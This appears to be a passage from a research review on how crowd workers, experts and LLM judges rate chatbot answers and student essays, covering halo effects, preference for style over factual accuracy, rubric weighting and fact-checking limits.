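Lohmann and colleagues found that trainee teachers who reported more experience in assessing texts tended to rank essays less accurately. Trainees who spent more time and went back and forth between essays to keep their scores consistent ranked them more accurately.

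## Crowd workers who marked factual errors in chatbot answers

Teachers grade essays mainly on qualities they can see on the page, but people who rate chatbot answers also have to notice false statements, often on subjects they know little about. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks, notice these errors. By then, a single overall rating from such workers had become the usual way to compare language models, and developers also used the ratings to train the models.

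The workers judged 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. Each text summarized a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. One group marked each text yes or no for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

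Most of these errors are visible in the text, though factual errors are the clearest exception. Inconsistency means misreporting something in the request, such as the article to be summarized, so a worker can check for it by comparing the answer with the request.

### What lowered the overall scores

Hosking and colleagues used the error marks to predict the overall scores with a model of the form

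S = b₀ − Σ bⱼeⱼ

where eⱼ is 1 if the text contains error j and 0 if it doesn't, so that bⱼ is the number of points the error costs. They fitted it by Lasso regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, α Σ|bⱼ|, that sets weak weights to zero. They chose α = 0.01.

Refusal had by far the most influence. Factual errors and inconsistencies also lowered the overall score, but much less. Four error types got no weight, but this is weak evidence that they didn't matter, because each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts. In the usual form of Lasso, the penalty reduces an error's weight by about α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of texts with the error, if the error is unrelated to the others. At 1% the reduction is a full point, so harmful content would have had to lower the score by more than a point to get any weight. At 20% the reduction is only 0.06 points, so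 the penalty can't explain the low weight of factual errors unless they were rare too.

The workers who gave overall scores may have missed the false statements. Or they may have noticed them and reasonably thought a wrong date in a useful summary was less serious than a refusal, since the yes-or-no marks don't record how bad an error was. The marks are also unreliable, and noise in a predictor usually lowers its weight. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, workers agreed at 0.64 on factual errors and 0.94 on refusals. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking facts. Refusals were also rare, at 3.5% of ordinary answers in their next experiment, which may explain part of the difference. If workers had marked 3.5% of texts as refusals at random, this measure of agreement would still have been about 0.93.

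The low weight of inconsistency is harder to explain by missing knowledge, because the workers had the article in front of them. It fits Hosking and colleagues' preferred explanation, that workers look for shortcuts and judge by what they can see quickly.

### Answers to a different request

Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some texts that a model had written for a different request. These texts should score worse on relevance and inconsistency, but on average they should be no less factual than the model's other texts. The researchers had told workers to mark factual errors regardless of what the request said.

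The workers marked the misplaced texts as less relevant and more inconsistent, and rightly did not mark them as more repetitive or badly formatted. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

The result for factual errors has another possible explanation. When a summary appears under the wrong article, nothing on the screen supports its claims, and a cautious worker might call them false. This doesn't explain the extra self-contradictions, which depend only on the summary's text. They are therefore the better evidence of a halo effect. The workers who marked the errors never had to give an overall score, so an overall impression can influence separate criteria even when nobody asks for one.

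### Confident and cautious answers

In the next experiment, the models received hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. One group of workers again marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third confirmed that the tone had changed as intended.

The instructions could also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their marks as the expert standard. They left out refusals, which had risen from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

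Compared with this standard, the workers underreported factual errors and inconsistencies overall, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A real change in accuracy should have moved both sets of marks in the same direction, so tone seems to have affected the workers' judgment of facts. Complex language had no significant effect on that judgment.

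The expert marks came from researchers who expected this effect, and the 300 examples included only about 60 of each of the five kinds of answer. The assertive and cautious answers also made different claims, so rewording the same claims in both tones would give a cleaner comparison.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive, or assertive answers may seem better.

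### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the errors more directly. They had the language model GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones, and others imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of English learners. Each type was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were more conspicuous. For example, one answer on reducing stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

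Judges saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, and two language models. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If answers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

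1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
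| Correct but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

When crowd workers judged the answers, the correct answer had an expected score of only 59% against the answer with several major errors, compared with 83% when experts judged them. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from the crowd workers by 121 points, almost twice as much as several major errors did.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the crowd workers' ratings. They often declared ties, and careless clicking pulls every rating toward the starting value of 1000, but that would have shrunk all the penalties in proportion, and the crowd's penalties were in a different order from the experts'. Experts penalized major factual errors twice as heavily as short length and five times as heavily as bad grammar, while the crowd penalized major factual errors about half as heavily as short length and slightly less than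 bad grammar. The experts' ratings rest on only 200 comparisons, so the exact sizes of their penalties are uncertain.

Wu and Aji's conclusion that judges rate false answers above short or ungrammatical ones is too broad, because their experts rated answers with several major factual errors well below both. The experts were not specialists in the subjects either, and a reader doesn't need specialist knowledge to doubt a claim about the benefits of ten cups of coffee. The crowd workers were therefore probably lenient toward major errors more because they lacked care than because they lacked knowledge. Even the experts hardly noticed a difference when an answer contained a single minor error, such as an invented name.

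Wu and Aji propose rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4 but not crowd workers. GPT-4 had preferred answers with major factual errors to answers with bad grammar, but when it rated accuracy separately, it scored the ungrammatical answers clearly higher (1018 against 794). Crowd workers rating accuracy alone scored short correct answers nearly the same as short answers with major errors (963 against 955). They also scored ungrammatical answers slightly lower than answers with several minor factual errors (1015 against 1036).

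The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because GPT-4 was asked for each rating in a separate query while they gave all three on one screen. Still, asking about accuracy separately can't help much if workers don't check the facts.

### Correctness scores that follow helpfulness

Ratings of separate qualities can also measure nearly the same thing. Nvidia's public dataset HelpSteer2 contains ratings of 21,362 chatbot answers. About 1,000 annotators took part, and at least three rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

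Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used 90 of these answers to test automatic judges. To meet their criterion for correctness, an answer must include all pertinent facts and contain no factual errors, so grading it requires a fact check. But the human correctness scores closely followed overall helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.94. They list this as a possible "annotation habit", a pattern in the scores that isn't part of the written criterion, but call this explanation exploratory.

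Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had already reported a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness across the whole dataset, up from 0.853 in an earlier one, and had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. They suggest that correctness became more important to helpfulness because almost all the newer answers were coherent. However, the earlier dataset had only one annotator per answer, while the newer one had several. Using several annotators reduces random error, which by itself tends to raise correlations.

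A strong link between correctness and helpfulness is unsurprising, since a false answer is rarely helpful. The annotators' guidelines strengthen the link by including completeness in correctness. To earn the top correctness score, an answer must include every necessary detail and fully carry out any task in the prompt, which is also much of what makes it helpful. Humphry and Heldsinger found the same kind of overlap in the descriptions in their story rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch's version of the correctness criterion omits the requirement to carry out the task, so the criterion looks more like a pure fact check than it was for the annotators.

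The correlation nevertheless seems too high to come only from a link between the two qualities. Different annotators agreed with one another at about 0.79 on each. If we treat this as the reliability of one annotator's score, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92.

The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness suggests that annotators made some of the same errors on both scales. If the errors had been independent, the correlation could have been no higher than about 0.92 for average scores and 0.79 for individual scores, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The margin over 0.92 is small, however, and the calculation is approximate.

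Shared errors could come from a halo effect, in which an answer that looks helpful gets undeserved points for correctness. They could also arise without one, because an annotator who overlooks a false claim will rate the answer too high on correctness and therefore too high on helpfulness. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an audit of training data, gives an example that fits either explanation. A student asked for studies on systems for reporting road conditions, and the chatbot listed several. The auditors could not verify four of the citations, yet the answer has the highest possible helpfulness score.

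The data don't show that good prose raised the correctness scores. Helpfulness correlated at only 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity, though coherence had little room to vary because most answers scored near the top. To separate a halo effect from a real link between helpfulness and correctness, researchers could plant false claims in otherwise identical answers and have some annotators score only correctness, with sources at hand. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the correctness scores add little information beyond helpfulness, which accounts for 89% of their variance.

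### Time, pay and search tools

Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice between two answers, and their experts took about two minutes per pair. Some later projects gave annotators more time or explicitly let them check facts. The 29 professional annotators of *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, could check facts with any tool and compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or about one set every 12 minutes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let annotators use search engines and other language models under strict guidelines. We can't tell from these permissions how often annotators checked facts.

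People miss factual errors even when the answers they compare differ little in style. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took 100 pairs of similar answers by the same model and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so they were right on about 63% of all pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue led annotators to miss errors.

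The problem persisted in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) despite the graders' expertise and good pay. The graders were PhD students who checked claims in AI-written research reports. They had written the research questions themselves, in areas where they had published, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They earned about $30 an hour. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and full payment depended on passing them.

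The students judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four out of five claims were false, so calling every claim unsupported would have scored 80%. The students must have accepted between about a quarter and a half of the false claims, depending on how well they did on the true ones. Huang and colleagues had found in a pilot study that a single hard claim could take hours to check and that attention faded over a long session.

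The students' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively better AI fact-checkers, without knowing how good each one was. Part of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again, and part from adopting the verdicts of systems that were usually right.

An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) shows why that second possibility matters. Raters who saw an AI assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. Raters who saw only search results did no better or worse than unaided raters, and may have ignored the results.

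Checking is easier when the claim is narrow and someone has already found the relevant passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators judged claims from chatbot answers alongside candidate evidence. Two more people then judged 50 of the claims from the passages the first group had used, and all the labels matched for 94% of those claims. The second round didn't test whether the first group had chosen the right passages. The work cost about $7.50 per claim. If an average answer in HelpSteer2 contained ten claims, checking the whole dataset this way would cost about $1.6 million.

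Citations in an answer might make it easier to check, but only if people look at them. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' choices between answers from models with web search, citations that supported a claim and citations irrelevant to it raised an answer's appeal almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users did prefer citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people evaluating research answers preferred fewer citations overall and penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, which a reader can notice without opening any sources.

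## A language-model judge asked for five criteria and a verdict

Human fact-checking is slow and expensive, so developers often have an LLM judge compare chatbot answers instead. Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of this kind from 2024, uses 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers.

The model under test answers all 500 requests. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, an early version of GPT-4. Under the original prompt, the judge has to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the other two, and consider how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It then picks one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever answer comes first. The benchmark turns the 1,000 verdicts into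 a rating much like the Elo ratings that Wu and Aji used, counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. The final score is the model's expected win rate against the baseline.

To find out what determines this verdict, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote the prompt so that the judge compared the two answers on five criteria and then gave its overall verdict in the same reply. The prompt assigned no weights to the criteria and instructed the judge not to mix them or favour longer answers.

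This is a mixed rubric. Correctness is the criterion that most clearly needs knowledge from outside the text, and even correctness covers typos and formatting instructions, which a judge can check by reading. The judge had no answer key, and the new prompt told it not to write its own answer. (In a separate test, leaving out that step hardly changed the rankings.)

### Which criteria matched the overall score

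The tested models included fine-tuned versions of the small model Llama 3 8B, several GPT models, and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. Feuer and colleagues correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. The table gives the average correlation for four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

| Criterion | What the prompt asked for | Correlation with overall score |
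|---|---|---|
| Style | Varied, creative and friendly writing, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries | 0.999 |
| Completeness | Everything the audience needs to understand the answer | 0.963 |
| Correctness | True facts, no typos or misleading generalizations, all instructions followed | 0.881 |
| Safety | No help with the parts of a request that are illegal or harmful | 0.727 |
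| Conciseness | No rambling or unnecessary detail | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues had expected a judge without instructions about weights to treat the criteria equally. They conclude that judges instead favour style and completeness and nearly ignore some of the other criteria. That fits conciseness, but the correlation of 0.881 for correctness is too high to suggest that the judges ignored it. The lower correlation for safety doesn't show that they gave it little weight either, because most models had nearly the same safety score.

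The range of models also helps explain the high correlations. Almost any measure of quality would put GPT-4 far above OPT-125M, and a few easy comparisons like this can produce a high correlation by themselves.

These correlations are also across models, not across single answers. Suppose models' average quality has a variance of 0.25, and scores for single answers vary around each model's average with a variance of 1, independently for style and for the verdict. Across single answers, style and verdict then correlate at 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. Averaging 500 answers per model reduces the variance around each model's average from 1 to 1/500, so the correlation across models is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.002) = 0.99. A judge could therefore give style little weight when choosing between two answers and still produce a nearly perfect correlation across models.

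It is also doubtful that the style scores measured style as the prompt defined it. The top-ranked model was a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B called Magpie+DPO, which finished above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. One published example opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists largely of lists, and ends with a summary and "Good luck!" The judge had instructions to mark down these habits, yet the style ranking matched the overall ranking, so this model must also have come first for style. The judge may have applied its own idea of good style. Or the style scores may have reflected how good each answer seemed overall, in which case they would match the verdict even if style had no influence on the verdict.

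Tests with answer keys give some independent support for the paper's conclusion. Magpie+DPO is a model that had a second stage of training, in which it learned from preferences between pairs of answers. That stage raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. But its scores for safety and for following instructions also rose, so style may not explain all of the gain.

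Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena users' votes, but at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. The users' votes correlated somewhat better with those tests, at 0.65 and 0.68. However, the tests use different questions from Arena-Hard-Auto, and a model can be better at one set of questions than the other.

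### Answers with one fault added

Feuer and colleagues also altered Magpie+DPO's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. For one version, they changed one salient fact in each answer by hand. For the others, they told GPT-4o-mini to keep the meaning but make the answers sarcastic, as short as possible, or bland and repetitive.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the overall score |
|---|---|
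| Sarcastic tone | 96% |
| Compression | 63% |
| One salient fact made false | 13% |
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |

The percentages are relative to the original score. A 40.8% win rate, for example, would fall to 1.6% if the answers were sarcastic but only to 35.5% if each answer contained a false fact.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers directly changed the answers. But the changes differ greatly in size. The instructions for the sarcastic version asked for a tone as "cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible", and the published example has a jibe in almost every line. The false fact affects one line of the same long answer. Many people would also prefer an otherwise good answer with one mistake to one that mocks them throughout. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalized several major errors far more heavily than a single minor one, so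 the number and seriousness of the errors matter too.

The bland version also suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer style over facts. It went against the style criterion, which asked for a diverse vocabulary, yet the judge penalized it less than the false fact. The size of the change may explain this too, since the published example is only slightly reworded.

The compression result is more telling because shorter answers should have gained on conciseness, and the prompt even told the judge that short answers usually score higher on correctness. Some of the 63% loss may be fair, since the compressed example drops explanations that a reader could want. But a loss this large fits the low correlation for conciseness and suggests that a criterion can be named in a rubric and still have little influence.

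We can't tell from the 13% loss whether the judge missed the false facts or noticed them and gave them little weight, because Feuer and colleagues report only the change in the overall score. The published example advises the user to format data inconsistently "to facilitate easy querying". A careful reader could catch that mistake without outside knowledge, so the judge may have been lenient for reasons other than lacking an answer key.

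Feuer and colleagues also tested a superficial sign of quality that lowered scores. They added genuine references to a model's answers, either as a list at the end or spread through the text, and the scores fell by 49% and 48% respectively. GPT-4o-mini often described the references as unnecessary. Users of Search Arena, by contrast, had liked even irrelevant citations.

### Verdicts on individual answers

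Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turned from model averages to individual judgments. They used the same five criteria and fitted the equation

o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + ε

where o is the overall verdict on a five-point scale, fⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and ε is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, to allow for a judge that, say, gives credit for style only when the answer is correct.

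| Judge | Variance explained by the simple equation | With squares and products | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

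For the models' final ratings, the simple equation explained 99.8% of the variance and the longer one 100%. Feuer and colleagues blame the conversion to Elo-style ratings for hiding the disagreement in the individual judgments. Averaging would hide much of it anyway, as in the calculation above. A good fit is also easy to get with so few models. The longer equation would fit any single set perfectly whatever the data, because it has 21 coefficients and no set in the study had more than 12 models. The first paper's correlation of 0.999 is therefore poor evidence of how a judge chooses between two answers.

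However, not all of the unexplained variance is evidence of bad judging. The 2025 prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the task, but the equation keeps each criterion's weight fixed across tasks. Suppose a judge decides half the requests purely on correctness and the other half on style. If the two scores have equal variance and correlation r, the equation explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance in the verdicts. If the scores are uncorrelated, that is only 50%, even though a single criterion score determines each verdict.

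With r = 0.93, the share is 96.5%. In one setting, the average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Changing weights can explain little of the missing variance if that was true of individual answers, but could explain much more if it was true only of model averages. Feuer and colleagues do not say which they measured.

Technical failures also contributed. The software recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, which happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, depending on the setting. But if a perfectly consistent judge lost a fifth of its criterion scores this way, the equation would still explain roughly 80% of the variance. For GPT-4o-mini, which had almost no failures, the equation left 26% unexplained.

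The rest must come from inconsistency or from considerations outside the five criteria. Neither implies a preference for style. For example, a judge that chose its verdicts by tossing a coin would leave 100% unexplained without favouring anything.

### When the criterion scores are nearly the same

The high correlations between criteria make it hard to tell which one determines the verdict. Suppose that correctness and style scores correlate at 0.93. If a judge decides only by correctness, its verdicts correlate at 1 with correctness and 0.93 with style, and if it decides only by style, the two numbers are swapped. Small errors in the scores can hide this difference or reverse it.

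A regression has the same difficulty. With two predictors, the sampling variance of each estimated weight is proportional to

1 / (1 − r²)

which is 7.4 when r = 0.93. The standard error is therefore 2.7 times as large as it would be with unrelated scores, and at r = 0.99 it is 7.1 times as large. More data will reduce this error. But no amount of data will show whether a judge chose its verdict because of the style or gave the style score to match a verdict it was already leaning toward.

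The first paper has this problem too. If style correlates with the overall score at 0.999 and correctness does at 0.881, then style and correctness must correlate with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. Feuer and colleagues also analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many scores. Their results imply that correctness and style correlate at about 0.81 across individual judgments.

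One part of the original finding still holds. When a model's correctness and style scores conflicted, its overall score followed the style score. This could mean that style outweighed correctness, or that the style score was just another overall score. The high marks for Magpie+DPO's formulaic writing make the second explanation a serious possibility. The altered answers can distinguish between these explanations better than the correlations, but only if the changes in style and accuracy are of comparable size.

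High correlations between criteria also don't show by themselves that a judge can't tell the criteria apart, because even an ideal judge would find OPT-125M worse than GPT-4 in almost every respect. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes a similar objection to Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that the 2025 paper uses in a separate index of validity. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists and calculated the version of alpha for yes-or-no scores. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers, so it would be a mistake to read the value as the judge's own reliability. The same comparison would help interpret the correlations between criteria, but Arena-Hard-Auto has no error-free scores.

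When Feuer and colleagues had the judge score correctness, conciseness or style alone, the scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

### More detailed rubrics and a measure of fluency

If a judge's scores mostly reflect a general idea of good writing, a detailed description of the criterion should make little difference. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight datasets in which people had scored texts on 34 criteria in total. One prompt asked the judge only for a quality score. Another named the criterion, and a third also defined it and described what earned each score. The judge scored one criterion at a time, without a reference answer.

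The researchers compared these scores with perplexity, which needs no prompt for a judgment at all. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading everything before it. Smooth, conventional prose usually has low perplexity, so it serves as a rough measure of fluency. The table shows how closely each method matched the human scores, on average, for six of the seven models.

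| Model | Perplexity | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion brought GPT-4 Turbo's scores somewhat closer to people's, but describing it in full added almost nothing. The prompt that named no criterion already produced most of the agreement. The judge may have given much the same general score whatever the criterion. Other explanations are possible, since a capable model may already know what "fluency" means, and people's scores on different criteria were probably similar.

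Perplexity did best on criteria that mainly concern how well a text reads, where its correlation with human scores was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting. It was nearly useless for judging groundedness in conversations, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, while GPT-4 Turbo reached about 0.36 when the prompt named the criterion. A judge that relied on fluency would therefore do well on many text-only criteria but badly on at least some grounded ones.

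Perplexity captures more than fluency, though. Its correlation with human scores was 0.76 for completeness and 1.000 for harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness result reflects how strongly training discourages harmful text, but a perfect correlation more likely comes from having very few examples.

GPT-4 matched the human scores for logical correctness far better than Llama 3 70B, at 0.68 compared with 0.34. The weaker models rated most answers highly, including many that people had marked as illogical. Because they can't recognize wrong answers, such judges could shift a mixed grade toward style without any halo effect, like graders who give nearly every pupil the same mark for correctness. However, the study did not test a mixed rubric.

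Later work also finds that more detail has limited benefits. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), more detailed descriptions of the criteria made judges' scores more consistent. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people. It also summarizes research on essay scoring and instruction following in which examples and added context tended to help, while greater complexity hurt.

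### Newer judges

The judges in these experiments on style, verdicts and fluency date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of Feuer and colleagues' five-criterion test with current models. The closest recent work is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 21 openly available models, including large recent ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model chose the better answer in about 50,000 pairs and, in separate queries, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and factual accuracy.

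Cao and colleagues then used the attribute judgments to predict the judge's overall choices, and were right about 82% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with Feuer and colleagues' percentages, because guessing would be right about half the time and 87 attributes can capture more than five criteria can. But it suggests that these judges' choices weren't mostly noise.

The estimated weights differed between judges but stayed stable when the researchers split the data. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. Many of the attributes overlap, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail, so the earlier doubts about exact weights apply here too.

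The judges also disagreed about the facts. When two of them chose different winners, they still agreed on about 84% of the attribute comparisons, but on only 64% of those for factual accuracy and 66% of those for the correctness of the final answer. These figures exclude comparisons where swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's assessment. Agreement on which answer contained more hallucinations was 89%, so grounded attributes did not always produce disagreement.

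Cao and colleagues also put the six most important attributes for each dataset into a rubric. This brought all four judges closer to the reference choices, by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. The rubric moved the estimated weights toward the intended ones for three judges and away from them for the fourth, so a rubric can influence how a judge weighs criteria, but it doesn't set the weights. Calculating the verdict from separate attribute judgments, with explicit weights, worked better than the rubric for three judges and about equally well for the other.

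Other recent evidence suggests that language-model judges can distinguish between criteria. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as human experts did, though they grouped the criteria differently. Both judges separated the criteria far more sharply than crowd workers, whose four scores were almost interchangeable.

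But a judge can keep criteria apart and still miss a change in substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, length or format, while others changed the meaning, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators confirmed that the changes in meaning affected how far the claims overreached.

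The judges' verdicts changed in only 32% of the cases where the meaning had changed, using cut-offs that kept verdicts steady under at least 90% of the surface edits. The judges were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when it had been made more certain. The edits were small and the judges had only one criterion to apply, so neither a drastic change in tone nor competition from a style criterion can explain these misses.

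## Language models that score student essays criterion by criterion

Computers graded essays long before LLMs did. Early systems predicted a human grader's overall score from surface features such as essay length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026).

Essay length alone still predicts human scores well. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which people had scored from 1 to 6. They used 100 of the human scores to convert word counts into essay scores, then tested the conversion on the other essays. The converted scores agreed with the human scores at 0.688 on quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements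 more heavily. The best of 18 open-weight language models that scored the essays directly from the rubric reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays.

The human scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, and the typical open-weight model's scores at 0.42. The human correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer essays often have fuller arguments. But a program trained to imitate human scores can approximate them fairly well by counting words.

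### Halo in twelve judges

LLM judges can also score each criterion separately, but those scores may all reflect one general impression of the essay, as teachers' scores do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli audited 12 judges, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores. The 2,377 essays included 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English essays. Judges scored all five criteria for an ENEM essay in a single reply, giving up to 200 points for each.

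The judges differed most in severity. On a 1,000-point scale, the harshest averaged 189 points below the human reference scores and the most lenient averaged 30 points above. Severity is different from halo, because a judge that takes 20 points off every criterion of every essay may still distinguish between the criteria.

Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model like Kim's to separate the two. A residual is the difference between a judge's actual score and the score the model predicts. If the model predicts 120 on all five criteria for an essay and a judge gives it 160 on each, all five residuals are positive. If the same judge scores another essay below the prediction on all five, its residuals rise and fall together. To get the halo score, Sunkavalli divided each residual by its expected spread, then averaged the correlations between residuals across the ten pairs of criteria.

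This method doesn't count a good essay's high marks on every criterion as halo. But like Humphry's comparison of markers, it can't detect a halo that all the judges share.

### The comparison with trained raters

For a human baseline, Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for the trained raters of two sets of ASAP essays. The judges averaged 0.264 on the ENEM essays, compared with 0.148 for the raters, a difference just above the planned margin of 0.10. But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages on different criteria. After seeing this result, and following an independent review, Sunkavalli had 11 judges score the ASAP essays on the criteria the human raters had used.

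| Comparison | Halo score of judges | Halo score of trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on ENEM, raters on ASAP | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Both on ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained humans, and treats the question as unresolved, partly because a different first result might not have prompted the second check.

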